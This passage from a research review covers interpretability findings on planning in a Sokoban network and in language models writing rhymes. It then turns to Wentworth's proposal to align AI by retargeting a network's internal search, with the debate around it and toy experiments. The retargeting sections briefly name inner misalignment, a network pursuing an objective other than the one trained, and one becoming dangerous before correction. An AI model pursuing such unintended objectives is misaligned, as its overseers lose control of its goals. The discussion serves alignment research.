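The random set rules out the explanation that the path channels matter more only because there are more of them. But the test only shows how much the channels matter for memory. The other 37 channels include the ones that pass on the next move, which the network needs but can recalculate each time.

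Editing the channels also controlled the agent more reliably than using the earlier probes, mainly when changing the agent's own route. Editing the agent's path channels changed its next action as intended in 53.2% of cases, compared with 20.7% for the probe. For boxes, the rates were 86.3% and 82.5%, a difference within the margins of error. Editing the channels that hold the next move worked in about 99% of cases.

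A good explanation should also let researchers repair failures. The network can run on larger boards if a small probe replaces its final layers, but it fails on some simple levels once they are large enough. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the activations fade as paths get longer, because the network had learned on small boards. When they multiplied the kernels that update its memory by 1.2, the network solved a 40 × 40 version of the level with the dead end. It also solved zigzag levels up to 25 × 25, where the limit had been 15 × 15. A factor of 1.4 was too high for the 40 × 40 level, because the plan got stuck in a loop and the network could no longer prune the plan.

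Four more networks, trained from different random starting points, also developed short-term and long-term path channels and similar extension kernels. Most showed the same competition between directions, which had appeared in the main network by step 19 million of about 2 billion training steps. Bush and colleagues similarly found that, during the first 50 million training steps, their own network began to benefit from extra time as its plan became easier to decode. The method seems to be a stable result of training this design on this game. Bush and colleagues also report signs of planning in a non-recurrent Sokoban network and in a simplified Pac-Man game, but nobody has read the algorithms in those cases from the weights.

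*Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* gave teams of AI agents a trained Sokoban network and asked them whether it forms plans. The agents had no access to the web or to Bush and colleagues' results. The study divided Bush and colleagues' paper into 11 findings, and the agents recovered 8.33 of them on average. They did best at decoding future moves, did less well at interventions, and did not find the bidirectional search.

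The study, however, tested the agents by scoring them against the published answer. One of its two authors, Chung, also co-wrote the original paper, and the language models came out a year after that paper, so they may have seen it in training. The study suggests that the decoding results are fairly easy to reproduce, but it adds no independent evidence about how the network plans. The agents' failure to find bidirectional search also does little to weaken the evidence from the kernels that extend paths from both ends.

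### Which parts of search are there?

Taufeeque and colleagues list four parts of a textbook search program: a representation of states, a transition model, a heuristic for deciding what to explore, and a value function for choosing a plan. The network's extension kernels contain part of a transition model, and its preference for straight paths acts as a simple heuristic. The network has no unified representation of future boards. It plans for each box separately, and each layer keeps its own version of the plan.

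It is less clear whether the network has a value function. Taufeeque and colleagues compare the activations of the path channels to one, because they carry evidence for and against a path along its length and determine which path the network keeps. To test what these activations favour, they started the network with two unfinished routes, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer route, because its activation was stronger when it reached the target. When the longer route had three squares left to grow and the shorter one had two, the network chose the shorter one.

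The network thus selects the route that connects first, or the one that connects more strongly if both connect at once. This usually favours short routes because they take less time to grow, but the path channels do not count steps, even though training penalised each step. This process counts as search under a broad definition, because the network generates partial paths and chooses among them by activation strength.

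Taufeeque and colleagues go further and call it a learned optimiser, which is more debatable. Hubinger and colleagues' definition requires an explicitly represented objective, but in this network the preference for reaching targets is spread over many kernels, which also makes the planner hard to retarget. The abstract of the 2026 version more cautiously describes the algorithm as "planning-like" and does not mention a value function.

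Very little of this came from the network's structure alone. The researchers knew the rules of Sokoban, guessed that the plan would consist of directions, and labelled channels by comparing their activity with later moves. The network's design helped a great deal, because each activation belongs to a square on the board. With the labels, they could read directly from the weights how the network extends routes and how routes compete. Without the labels, someone might still notice kernels that shift activity by one square and groups of channels that suppress each other, but would not know that the activity represented routes for boxes.

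Taufeeque and colleagues could not label 21 channels, some of which seem to matter on harder levels. They also do not know why paths tend to grow towards boxes and targets up to 10 or 15 squares away. Moving the agent by one square, or slightly changing an obstacle's shape, can change which plan the network follows, even when nothing in the puzzle justifies the change. The agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, turns to another and then comes back to the first, which saves walking, but the explanation does not cover how it decides when to switch. The explanation therefore accounts well for how the network finds a route for one box, but much less well for how it coordinates four, although many of the irreversible mistakes in Sokoban come from moving boxes in the wrong order.

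## Do language models plan what they are going to write?

The Sokoban network stores its plan square by square, so researchers knew where to look for each future move. Text has no such layout. A language model writes one *token* at a time (a word, part of a word, or a mark such as a line break). It produces each token in one forward pass, which can use the activations from earlier positions. A model could therefore choose a word well in advance, store it in those activations and pick the intervening words to lead up to it. It could also improvise, choosing each token only as it writes it.

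### A rhyme chosen before the line begins

In a rhyming couplet, the last word of the second line has to rhyme with the last word of the first, but the words before it can vary. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used couplets to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in October 2024, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

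To see how the model wrote the line, the researchers split its computation into 30 million features, much as Lin and colleagues did for a chess network, and traced which features influenced which. At the line break, before the model began the second line, features for the sound of "grab it" had activated features for "rabbit" and "habit". The researchers had expected the model to improvise, combining the rhyme and the meaning only at the last word.

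When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model ended the line with "habit" instead and changed the words leading up to it. They could also inject a word unrelated to the poem. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", the model normally wrote "Illuminating the peaceful night", but with a "green" feature added it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". Across 25 random poems, the line ended with the injected word in 70% of cases. They also tried the change at other tokens in the carrot couplet, but it worked only at the line break.

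Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either their tool missed the features in the other poems, or the model does not always choose a rhyme in advance. Their tracing method gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so the couplets show that the model can plan a rhyme but don't establish how often it does.

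This is closer to what chess researchers call look-ahead, because the model represents one future word and not a series of steps, though most studies of language models call it planning. The pair "rabbit" and "habit" comes closer to search, since the model had two candidates and used the second when the first was removed. But the experiments do not show why the model chose "rabbit" first. It may have evaluated which word would make a better line, or the word "carrot" may simply have activated "rabbit" more strongly.

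### Why decoding a future word is not enough

In most earlier work, researchers looked for planning by decoding. If a probe could predict later text from the model's present activations, they took this as a sign of planning. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, object that a probe could do this for a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, even though the model may only be adding two to the last number each time. A future word can be easy to decode just because the text so far makes it predictable.

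They therefore require a representation of the future word or concept that meets two conditions:

1. **Forward planning.** The representation causes the model to write that word later, and not merely as the very next token.
2. **Backward planning.** The same representation causes the model to write earlier words that make the future word fit.

A model writing "The capital of Texas is Austin" may meet only the first condition. It may already represent "Austin" when it reaches "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin", but it would write "is" either way. The carrot couplet meets both conditions because the "rabbit" features also promote the word "like" in "like a starving rabbit".

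### Planning for the next word but one

Hanna and Ameisen tested the two conditions on five of Alibaba's Qwen-3 models, which have public weights and 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In the simplest task, a model completes sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". To choose "an" over "a", the model must use the noun "accountant" before writing it. Since "a" is much more common in English, a model that does not look ahead can write "a" every time and usually be right.

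All five models got more than 80% of the "a" cases right, but only the largest did so for "an". The two smallest always chose "a", and the other two fell in between. In a similar task with "is" and "are", the smaller models could work out how many dogs were left but still wrote phrases like "there are 1 dog", which suggests that their difficulty was not in finding the answer.

The researchers then looked for features that were active just before the article and promoted the expected noun or responded to texts containing it. When they set these features to zero in examples that a model had got right, the model did worse on "an" and about the same on "a". When they multiplied the features by five in examples that a model had got wrong, the model did far better on "an". This worked even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, which suggests they have a weaker version of the same mechanism.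 Multiplying random features did not help.

The "accountant" feature might instead raise the score of "an" directly, without any intermediate step. To check, Hanna and Ameisen changed the planning features while freezing all the others. The effects became much weaker, and boosting the planning features did harm as often as it helped. The noun features therefore act largely through other features, such as ones that promote "an". This is good causal evidence for both conditions, but only over the shortest possible distance, since the noun comes immediately after the article.

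In couplets, by contrast, the 14-billion-parameter model usually began the second line with little preparation, though it rhymed correctly about 60% of the time. Near the end of the second line, features that detect an approaching line ending became active. They directed attention back to the end of the first line, and the model copied the rhyme sound from there.

Hanna and Ameisen replaced the features for this sound with those of another rhyme. The larger models then used the new rhyme up to about 40% of the time, which meets the first condition. To test the second, they took the line a model wrote under this intervention, removed its last word and let the model finish it with the intervention still active. The model produced the new rhyme about as often as when it finished its original line, so the changed words in the middle did not make the new rhyme more likely.

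In only a small minority of couplets, Hanna and Ameisen found features for a specific upcoming word, such as "night", that became active before the phrase "in the night". Adding such features while a model continued a children's story sometimes made it write the whole phrase, more often in larger models. So models may do some planning across a few words.

### Six studies, six tests

In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) reached a more positive conclusion. They tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, including Qwen-3 models, and called planning a universal mechanism. They steered each model at a single token by adding 1.5 times the difference between its average activations for two rhymes, calculated from 85 lines per rhyme. Steering at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in every model. In all but the weakest models, the new rhyme appeared about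 as often as the correct rhyme did without steering.

To test for backward planning, they remove the first line and the last word of the second, then ask the model to complete what is left. If the remaining words lead towards the rhyme, the model should still produce it more often than chance. All the models did, and they produced the new rhyme at a similar rate when completing lines written under steering.

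Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, asked whether models store the rhyme at the line break, as Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to. They examined 14 models from three families, with up to 70 billion parameters. In the larger models, probes could decode the coming rhyme from the line break. But when they patched in activations there from a line with a different rhyme, only Gemma-3-27B, a Google model, changed its rhyme. It did so in 63% of runs at the best layer, though the plausible range is 48% to 78% because they tested only five pairs of lines. In the other models, patching at the line break had almost no effect, while patching at the rhyme word usually changed the rhyme in all but the smallest.

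Two further studies used small models. The first, *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026), uses "prolepsis" to mean an early commitment that later layers do not correct. The prompts ended just before the rhyme word. In one prompt, Jacopin suppressed the features for the natural rhyme and injected a feature for "around" at each token in turn. Intervening at the last token raised the probability of "around" from about 5 in 100 million to 46%, but intervening at any earlier token hardly changed it.

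*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) sets out two general criteria for planning that don't assume how far ahead a model plans. First, a feature must promote a future token. Second, suppressing that feature must change the next token, change at least one token in between and remove the future token from the output. Given the carrot line, Gemma-2-2B wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", but none of its features met both criteria. Features that promote "habit" mattered only at the last word. On programming tasks, the same model sometimes met the criteria and sometimes improvised, even within one answer.

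| Study | Models | What the researchers changed | What responded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Features for a word, at the line break | The last word and the words before it |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3, 0.6 to 14 billion parameters | Features for a noun or a rhyme sound | The article before the noun; the rhyme, but with little sign of preparation |
| Maar and colleagues | 23 models, 1 to 32 billion | Average difference between two rhymes, mostly at the first line's last word | The rhyme, and to some extent the words before it |
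| Ma and Rui | 14 models, 0.6 to 70 billion | All activations at one token | The rhyme, but at the line break only in Gemma-3-27B |
| Jacopin | Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B | Features for a word, at each token in turn | The very next word |
| Nainani and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | Features for any later token | Some programs, but not the carrot couplet |

### How much of this is real disagreement?

Much of the conflict comes from where the researchers intervened. Steering at the last word of the first line changes the model's representation of what it has to rhyme with. This would have the same effect on a model that writes the second line without planning and uses that word only when it reaches the end. The result therefore shows that the model uses the rhyme word, but not that it plans ahead. An effect at the line break is more informative. A line break has no sound, so the model must already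 have moved information about the rhyme there.

The two studies mostly agree on that narrower question. Maar and colleagues could also steer Gemma 3 27B strongly at the line break. The only other model in which this worked was Gemma 2 9B, which Ma and Rui did not test. In Gemma 3 27B, Ma and Rui found that the influence of the rhyme word drops around layer 30, as the influence of the line break rises. Five attention heads do most of the copying from the rhyme word to the line break. When Ma and Rui patched only what these heads carry, the rhyme changed in 57% of runs, about nine-tenths of the full effect. Size alone does not explain the difference between models, since a Llama model with 70 billion parameters showed nothing similar.

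Gemma 2 9B is probably the model with the best evidence for both conditions over more than one word. After "The house was built with sturdy, reddish brick", it continued "And stood for years, enduring". At that point "every", as in "every trick", scored higher than "sun", as in "sun and rain". When Maar and colleagues steered the model at the line break towards rhymes with "rain", the score of "sun" minus the score of "every" rose from −2.6 to 5.48. When they removed the steering and copied in only the steered outputs of two attention heads, the difference was 4.61, so the two heads carried (4.61 + 2.6) ÷ (5.48 + 2.6) = 89% of the effect. In three other couplets, the same heads carried 59% to 93%. The rhyme information at the line break changed a word two places before the rhyme.

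The tests of backward planning seem to conflict more directly, because both studies included Qwen-3 models, but the tests gave the models different information. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, so only the words of the second line could help the model find the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line and the steering, so the model still had the rhyme sound and could use it to end many different lines. A slight influence of the middle words could therefore show up in Maar and colleagues' test but not in Hanna and Ameisen's. Maar and colleagues' test also doesn't show how early the influence begins. "Bathed in a golden" leads naturally to "light", but the model may have settled on "light" only shortly before writing "golden".

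In Jacopin's results, the commitment to a word happens in earlier layers of a forward pass, not several words ahead. The first version of the paper presented the results as a replication of the Haiku finding. A July 2026 revision corrects this, reporting that the effective position is the last token of the prompt and that the line break has no causal effect in these models. Since the word that changes is the next one the model writes, the experiment does not meet Hanna and Ameisen's first condition.

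Nainani and colleagues' criteria are stricter, but they could still produce false positives. In one convincing case, the model was sorting a list of pairs by their second element. It wrote a comma after the name of the list because it was going to add a sorting rule containing the number 1. Suppressing the features for "1" made it close the bracket instead. In another case, the feature that supposedly planned the "2" in a formula was in the first layer, at the word "find" in the task description, more than 160 tokens earlier. The first layer can hardly have worked out the formula, so a learned association seems more likely than planning. Suppressing a feature could also produce a false positive by sending the program in a different direction, which tends to remove tokens the model would otherwise have written. The researchers did exclude cases where the future token already appeared in the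 prompt or where suppression produced nonsense.

### Measuring a plan without reading it

All these tests require someone to know which word or rhyme to look for. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, need much less. They measure how much a network's states before it starts answering reveal about its states later on, without asking what either set of states represents. The procedure has three steps:

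1. **Compress.** A separate network assigns each set of activations one code from a fixed list, such as a number from 1 to 256. A second part must reconstruct the activations from the code as well as it can, which forces the codes to preserve major differences.
2. **Count.** The researchers run many prompts and count how often each early code occurs together with each later code.
3. **Compare.** From these counts they calculate the *mutual information*, which is how much knowing one code reduces uncertainty about the other.

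For an early code *a* and a later code *b*, the formula is

I = Σ *p*(*a*, *b*) × log₂ [ *p*(*a*, *b*) ÷ (*p*(*a*) × *p*(*b*)) ]

Suppose there are two early codes, X and Y, and two later ones, P and Q, and each occurs half the time. In 100 prompts, X occurs with P 40 times and with Q 10 times, while Y occurs with P 10 times and with Q 40 times. The mutual information is then 0.8 × log₂(0.4 ÷ 0.25) + 0.2 × log₂(0.1 ÷ 0.25) = 0.28 bits. It would be 0 bits if all four combinations were equally common, and 1 bit if X always occurred with P and Y with Q. The calculation is the same whatever the codes represent.

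Ustaomeroglu and colleagues tested how far ahead a network's early states carry information about its later output. They measured how much information one code for all layers except the last, over the whole prompt, shared with a code for the last layer at each token the network then wrote. They trained their own networks, with the same design as the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-3. One group learned to continue sequences from an artificial grammar, in which mostly local rules determine the next symbol. In these networks, the shared information fell to about a fifth of its initial level within ten tokens.

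The other group of networks had to find a path between two nodes of a graph, given as a shuffled list of edges. Their early states remained informative about later steps. On paths with two nodes between the start and the goal, these states carried more information about the second of these nodes than about the first. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues suggest that the networks work backwards from the goal, much as Brinkmann and colleagues found in their tree-climbing transformer.

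A second experiment looked for alternatives that the network did not choose. Each graph had two correct paths, which shared only the start and the goal, and at least one decoy of the same length that never reached the goal. The researchers considered only graphs that the network solved. They divided the information its early states shared with the unused correct path by the information they shared with a decoy:

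| Training | Four-node paths: ratio | Accuracy | Six-node paths: ratio | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the next token | 7.60 | 92% | 1.45 | 60% |
| Predict two tokens ahead as well | 6.29 | 88% | 1.82 | 85% |

The prompt lists the edges of both the unused path and the decoy, so copying the prompt alone cannot produce a ratio above 1. The network has distinguished nodes on a correct path from nodes on a decoy, as we would expect if it stored several candidates. However, a network that traces connections back from the goal would also pick up both correct paths and no decoy, without ever comparing the two correct paths.

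The counting example also shows a limit of the horizon measurement. A model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 would score 0 bits, because its states don't vary from run to run. But if the prompt makes it start from 0 in half the runs and from 1 in the other half, the starting number determines every later number. Early and late states could then share a full bit at any distance, even if the model only ever adds two. Like the probes for GPT-OSS-20B's next steps on a grid, the measurement shows that information is present, but not that the network uses it.

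A low value may also mean only that the compression lost the relevant detail, since on the shorter paths it reduces an average of 591,360 numbers to one of 256 codes. In artificial tests with a known amount of shared information, the codes ranked the cases correctly. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues therefore interpret only comparisons within one task, averaged over many prompts. On ordinary text, they did not measure the horizon and used the method only to find which earlier states are most informative about the next tokens.

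This method requires less decoding of content than any other applied to language models. The horizon measurement needs only the position of each token, though the test for unused paths requires knowing which paths are correct. Patching could supply the missing causal evidence. An experimenter could compress only the activations at the last token of the prompt into codes, find two prompts with different codes but the same next step, and copy the activations at that token from one prompt to the other. If the later steps changed, this would show that the network uses information it had prepared at that token, without anyone having to decode the information.

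### Steps that a model does not write down

Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) takes the opposite approach, which is to read as much content as possible. For each token in a model's vocabulary, the researchers calculated a direction in the activations that, on average over a thousand texts, makes the model more likely to write that token, now or later. They could then list the words a model was disposed to use at any moment, including words it never wrote.

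One prompt asked for the number of legs on "the animal that spins webs". The word "spider" appeared in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, though it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the amounts of the "spider" and "ant" directions and changed nothing else, the answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 such questions, these swaps produced the expected new answer 54% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

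The models seem to find the animal first and the number afterwards, because swapping the animals took effect about 17% earlier than swapping the answers. If the animal swap worked only because the "spider" direction already contained some of the answer "8", both swaps should take effect at the same depth. Opus 4.5 also calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 in stages within a single forward pass. The top word was first 21, then 42 and finally 49, and patching confirmed this order. The model took these steps without writing them out, but they involved no choice between alternatives.

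A couplet from the same study meets both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions. After "The soldier marched into the night", the model wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight", and "fight" was already readable at the start of the line. Swapping "fight" for "light" changed the ending to "morning light", so the planned word also determined the word before it. This is one example, though, and the change reaches back only one word.

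To find out what these readable representations are for, the researchers removed the ten strongest at each token, except those for words the model was about to write. In the most severe version of this removal, accuracy on the two-step questions dropped almost to zero, while accuracy on multiple-choice knowledge questions and sentiment judgements hardly changed. Accuracy on mathematical word problems fell much less when the model could write out its steps. The representations seem to store intermediate results that the model would otherwise have to write out.

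The readable directions do not cover everything a model computes. When researchers replaced the "Spanish" direction with the "French" one while the model processed a Spanish passage, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author in the passage's language, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The readable directions account for at most 10% of the variation in the activations, and each stands for a single token. This method could miss a plan in any other format.

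In another experiment, the model had to decide explicitly whether to repeat its last choice or switch, after being told that the choice had made it either happy or sad. The prompt named both strategies, but only the appropriate one was strongly present in the activations. Swapping the two there reversed the decision. The method thus located the strategy the model had selected, but not a comparison that led to it.

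## Can a network's search be given a new target?

When researchers injected the word "green" into Claude 3.5 Haiku's activations, the model wrote a line of verse that led up to that word. *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (Wentworth, 2022) proposes a much more ambitious edit of this kind to align AI systems, which means getting them to pursue what people intend. Researchers would find a network's search process and its internal concept of what people want, then make that concept the target of the search. Wentworth calls this "just retarget the search".

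The proposal needs two assumptions:

1. **A usable concept.** The network has an internal concept of whatever people choose as the target. Wentworth's candidates include human values, what the user intends, imitation of a human, and corrigibility (roughly, accepting correction). This relies on some version of the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, the idea that people and machines tend to form many of the same concepts.
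2. **A retargetable search.** Training produces a general-purpose search process that can work towards many different targets.

If both hold, the edit solves the *inner alignment problem*, which is that a network may pursue a different objective from the one its programmers trained it on. People would still have to choose a good target. Wentworth did not think the method was robust enough for a superintelligent system, where a slightly wrong target could be disastrous.

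An experimenter might find the search from its structure alone, but finding the concept of what people want requires reading what the network represents. Wentworth expected setting the target to be more like writing it in the network's internal language than picking a concept from a list. Some targets might be hard to express in that language, and Wentworth guessed that "what the user intends" would be easier than "human values". Researchers would probably also have to repeat the edit during training, while the search was still forming, so that the network didn't become dangerous before they changed its target.

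### What a separate target looks like

A* (pronounced "A star") is a standard route-finding program. For each place it could explore next, it adds the number of steps taken to reach it to an estimate of the steps still to go, then explores the place with the lowest total first. One simple estimate is the number of steps that would remain if there were no walls.

Take the ring maze again, with A1, B1 and C1 on the bottom, A2, B2 and C2 on top, and a wall between B1 and B2. From A1, the program can go to B1 or A2:

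| Next cell | Steps so far | Estimate and total for target C1 | Estimate and total for target B2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 1 | 1, total 2 | 1, total 2 |
| A2 | 1 | 3, total 4 | 1, total 2 |

With C1 as the target, the program explores B1 and then reaches C1. With B2 as the target, B1 and A2 have equal totals. If the program tries B1 first, the wall stops it from going up, and continuing to C1 would bring the total to 4, so it turns to A2 and reaches B2 from there. The two runs differ only in the target entry, which A* uses to calculate the estimates and to check whether it has arrived.

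Training may favour such an entry because it lets a search reuse one procedure for subproblems, such as finding a route to Sacramento on a drive from Los Angeles to Seattle. This reuse also makes the edit harder, because the entry may hold Sacramento at one moment and Seattle at another. Wentworth wanted to change only the outermost target, with the search still setting subtargets as before.

### Would a network have such a search?

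In the discussion under *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah called retargeting an interesting baseline but gave two reasons to prefer more complicated schemes. First, these schemes don't assume that the model performs a retargetable search, an assumption Shah thought would probably be false of the systems that matter. Second, they benefit from imperfect interpretability tools. In *debate*, for example, two AI systems argue in front of a judge, and one could point out that the other has activations related to making pathogens. Retargeting gains nothing from such partial knowledge, because it requires finding both the search and the target concept. Wentworth agreed that the choice depended on these two points.

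Evan R. Murphy asked Shah why the systems that matter would lack such a search. Shah answered that expecting them to have one is a very specific claim about how intelligence works, that the arguments for it are fairly weak, and that search is inefficient. A model with 10¹⁵ operations available might compare ten plans, or a million, but it can't compare 10¹⁰⁰, so most of the work lies in proposing good ones. Picking one plan out of 10¹⁰⁰ takes 332 bits of optimisation. Comparing a million plans supplies about 20 of those bits, so the process that proposes the million has to supply the other 312. If only the comparison were retargeted, that process would still propose plans suited to the old goal.

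Wentworth objected that Shah seemed to be picturing search as guessing and checking, whereas A* uses heuristics to avoid most of the guesses. Shah replied that the heuristics would then need changing too. In the ring maze, for example, if someone changes the target from C1 to B2 but the program keeps its stored estimates for C1, it explores C1 before it tries A2. In a large maze it could spend most of its time in the wrong area.

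Wentworth answered that a search can generate its own heuristics by *relaxation*, ignoring some constraints and solving the easier problem that remains. For example, it can estimate the distance to any target by counting steps as if there were no walls. Many heuristics also depend more on the environment than on the goal, such as knowing where a city's bridges are.

Shah then distinguished two designs. In the first, the whole system is one search with one goal, and training is likely to fill it with heuristics for that goal. In the second, the system calls a search routine to solve many different problems. Wentworth had something like the second design in mind, with the search itself choosing many of the subproblems. Shah found this plausible and saw no strong reason why retargeting would fail in such a system, but still expected real systems to be tuned to their training, with search playing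 a minor role.

They also disagreed about people. Shah doubted that anyone could retarget an adult's search, even if they could read and edit the brain. Wentworth thought it would basically work, though the result would pursue its target single-mindedly and be quite unlike a normal human. As evidence, Wentworth listed jobs that a colleague had done, such as finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice. But people take on such jobs because someone asks them to, much as a language model responds to a prompt. These examples show that a person can work towards many targets, but not that the brain holds the target in one place where someone could overwrite it.

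### The chess engine that wants pawns

Mark Xu illustrated the problem of specialised heuristics with the chess engine Stockfish. Its search could in principle pursue any goal on the board, but its methods for judging positions are specialised for winning. If its goal were changed to maximising its number of pawns, those methods would be of little use, and its tables of solved endgames would probably need recomputing. Xu thought good heuristics multiply a search's speed, so a retargeted system might be unable to compete with one that had kept its original goal.

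Other participants replied that the AI systems they worried about would have to be good at unfamiliar tasks, which favors general methods. One added that inefficiency might not matter if people could retarget all the relevant systems. Xu answered that it would matter under even moderate competition. The exchange didn't settle how much efficiency retargeting would lose. A system that can learn new heuristics could recover from the edit, but someone would have to let it learn, and nobody knows how long that would take.

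Murphy suggested that instead of retargeting a search, researchers who could detect it and read its target could retrain the model under different conditions until it developed the target they wanted. They might not have to finish each training run, since the search could appear and settle on a target early. This avoids the problem of mismatched heuristics, because the heuristics and the target would develop together. Reading the target correctly would still take as much decoding as it does in Wentworth's method.

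### Keeping the target on the right concept

Even a correct edit could go wrong later. Suppose a network has learned a concept of "what the user intends" from short office tasks. In those tasks, what the user would approve of now and what they would approve of after seeing the consequences are nearly always the same, so training doesn't require the network to distinguish them. Once the network can carry out plans with distant consequences, the two start to differ, and the edit doesn't determine which one the search will follow.

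Steven Byrnes raised this difficulty in the discussion as an open problem. A system can encounter cases that a concept does not clearly cover, either because it keeps learning or because it produces a plan unlike anything it has encountered before. Byrnes also pointed out that a system early in training may not yet have the concept, and that its own intentions may be especially hard to locate. An experimenter can show a network pictures of cheese and see which activations respond, but has no equivalent picture of the network's intentions.

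But Byrnes noted that retargeting doesn't require the search to come from training. Programmers could build a planner around a learned world model and then set the value of particular concepts by hand. This removes the second assumption but leaves the problem of finding and fixing the right concept.

### Moving the cheese inside a network

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) came closest to an early test. They studied a network with 3.5 million parameters that steers a mouse through mazes. In training, the cheese was always in the top-right part of the maze. When it was elsewhere, the network sometimes steered the mouse to the cheese and sometimes toward the top-right corner.

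In about 5,000 mazes where the two routes divide, three distances predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the mouse would reach the cheese. Always guessing that it would gave 71.4%. The straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese seemed to matter even after accounting for the number of steps. A planner looking for the shortest route would use only the number of steps, so part of the network's behaviour looks like a reflex triggered by nearby cheese.

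The network has 128 channels at its halfway point, each a 16 × 16 map of the maze. Mini and colleagues found by eye that 11 of them were active where the cheese was. They replaced the activations in these channels with activations from a different maze. Across 200 mazes, this changed the most likely move at the fork 40% of the time when the other maze had its cheese in a different place, and 11% of the time when the cheese was in the same place. The channels therefore carry the cheese's position and a little other information.

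Next, they set a single one of the 32,768 activations to 5.5, a value they had tuned on one maze. The mouse often went to the corresponding place and ignored the real cheese. To measure this, they removed the cheese, targeted each square in turn and took the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves leading directly there:

(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *pₙ*)^(1/*n*)

On 13 × 13 mazes, the mouse's probability of taking each step along the direct route to the chosen square averaged 0.647 with one channel edited and 0.695 with all 11 edited. At 0.647 per step, the mouse would go straight to a square ten steps away only 1.3% of the time (0.647¹⁰), though it may still arrive after a detour. The edit worked less well for squares far from the path to the top-right corner. Placing real cheese on a square worked better than any edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking the cheese.

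The experiment found something like a separate target, but it probably changed the network's representation of where the cheese was rather than its goal. Subtracting the effect of the cheese from the activations often had the same result as hiding the cheese, while adding that effect a second time did not make the mouse seek the cheese more strongly. The experiment also doesn't show that the network searches. These mazes have no loops, so dead-end filling would solve them. That method would also respond to an edit to the goal's position, and it doesn't compare routes.

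### Three keys and a gem

A later experiment tried several targets at once, using a game in which the agent must collect blue, green and red keys in that order, open the matching locks and reach a gem. The experimenters trained a smaller network, with five convolutional layers, and looked for channels that tracked each object. The same channels responded to all four objects, at different strengths.

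They then built a cross-shaped maze with one object in each arm and no locks, so the agent could go to any of them. It took the blue key first in 93% of runs, although the gem was freely available. Adding the same number to every activation in a late layer changed this:

| Number added | Main effect |
|---|---|
| 0 | Blue key in 93% of runs |
| +4.8 | Green key in 94% |
| −5.8 | Red key in 52% |

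An edit to the first layer gave the best rate for the gem, 50%. The agent mostly kept its ability to navigate throughout.

Such a crude edit probably works because the network uses negative activations to mark places it still has to visit. In one channel, the average rose from −12.6 to −0.8 during a game as the agent collected the objects. Raising all the activations would therefore make the network behave as if it had already collected the blue key, and the green key comes next. The network would then be skipping ahead in a fixed routine rather than accepting a new target. This explanation doesn't account for why lowering the activations leads to the red key, and the experimenters could not predict which number would produce which target.

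A different edit gave firmer evidence about the mechanism. When the researchers set the activations to zero in three arms of the cross, the agent went to the fourth every time. When they shuffled the objects, it still avoided the edited arms, whatever was in them. Zero is within these activations' normal range, so this result is less likely to come from an abnormal state. But the edit controls only where the agent goes, so it would not help direct the agent to collect, for example, all the red things in an unfamiliar maze.

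### New goals, but only through more training

*Can We Change the Goals of a Toy RL Agent?* (2025) tested the proposal in Craftax, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft, chosen to encourage general-purpose search. The agent has to survive, gather materials and make tools. Many tasks depend on others. For example, making a pickaxe requires a crafting table, which requires wood. The agent was a transformer with about 5 million parameters, trained for a billion steps.

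The experimenters first trained probes to predict the agent's next achievement, the next item it would gather or craft, and the next square it would interact with. The probes were accurate, but so were probes that received only the agent's observation, because the sensible next step is often obvious from the screen. Steering the agent with the probes' directions did not make it pursue other goals.

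They had more success changing the weights. They trained copies of the agent for another 50 million steps on a single new reward, such as killing cows, making torches or placing stone on water, while penalising large changes to the weights. They then copied only the most changed weights into the original agent. Copying between 500 and 50,000 weights, or 0.01% to 1% of the total, was enough for the agent to match the retrained copy on the new task. When they copied the weights for two tasks together, the agent usually pursued both.

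The study concluded that the agent has reflexes that experimenters can partly retarget, but no retargetable reasoning over long horizons. Training for coal may just strengthen the rules that already make the agent mine coal when it sees some. The evidence against long-range reasoning is weaker than this conclusion suggests, because the probes covered only a few possible goals in a linear format. But the finding that each task has its own set of weights is evidence against a single target that someone could set to anything. The method also needed more training for every new goal, which the proposal was supposed to avoid.

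A stronger test would be to make an agent pursue a goal it had never been rewarded for. In 2024, one experimenter prepared such a test by rewarding an agent alternately for fetching blue and purple keys. The agent soon needed only a little training to switch between them, which suggests that the two skills share most of their machinery. The experimenter planned to edit the agent so that it fetched a colour it had never pursued, but had not yet tried this at the time of the report.

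### Attempts from 2026

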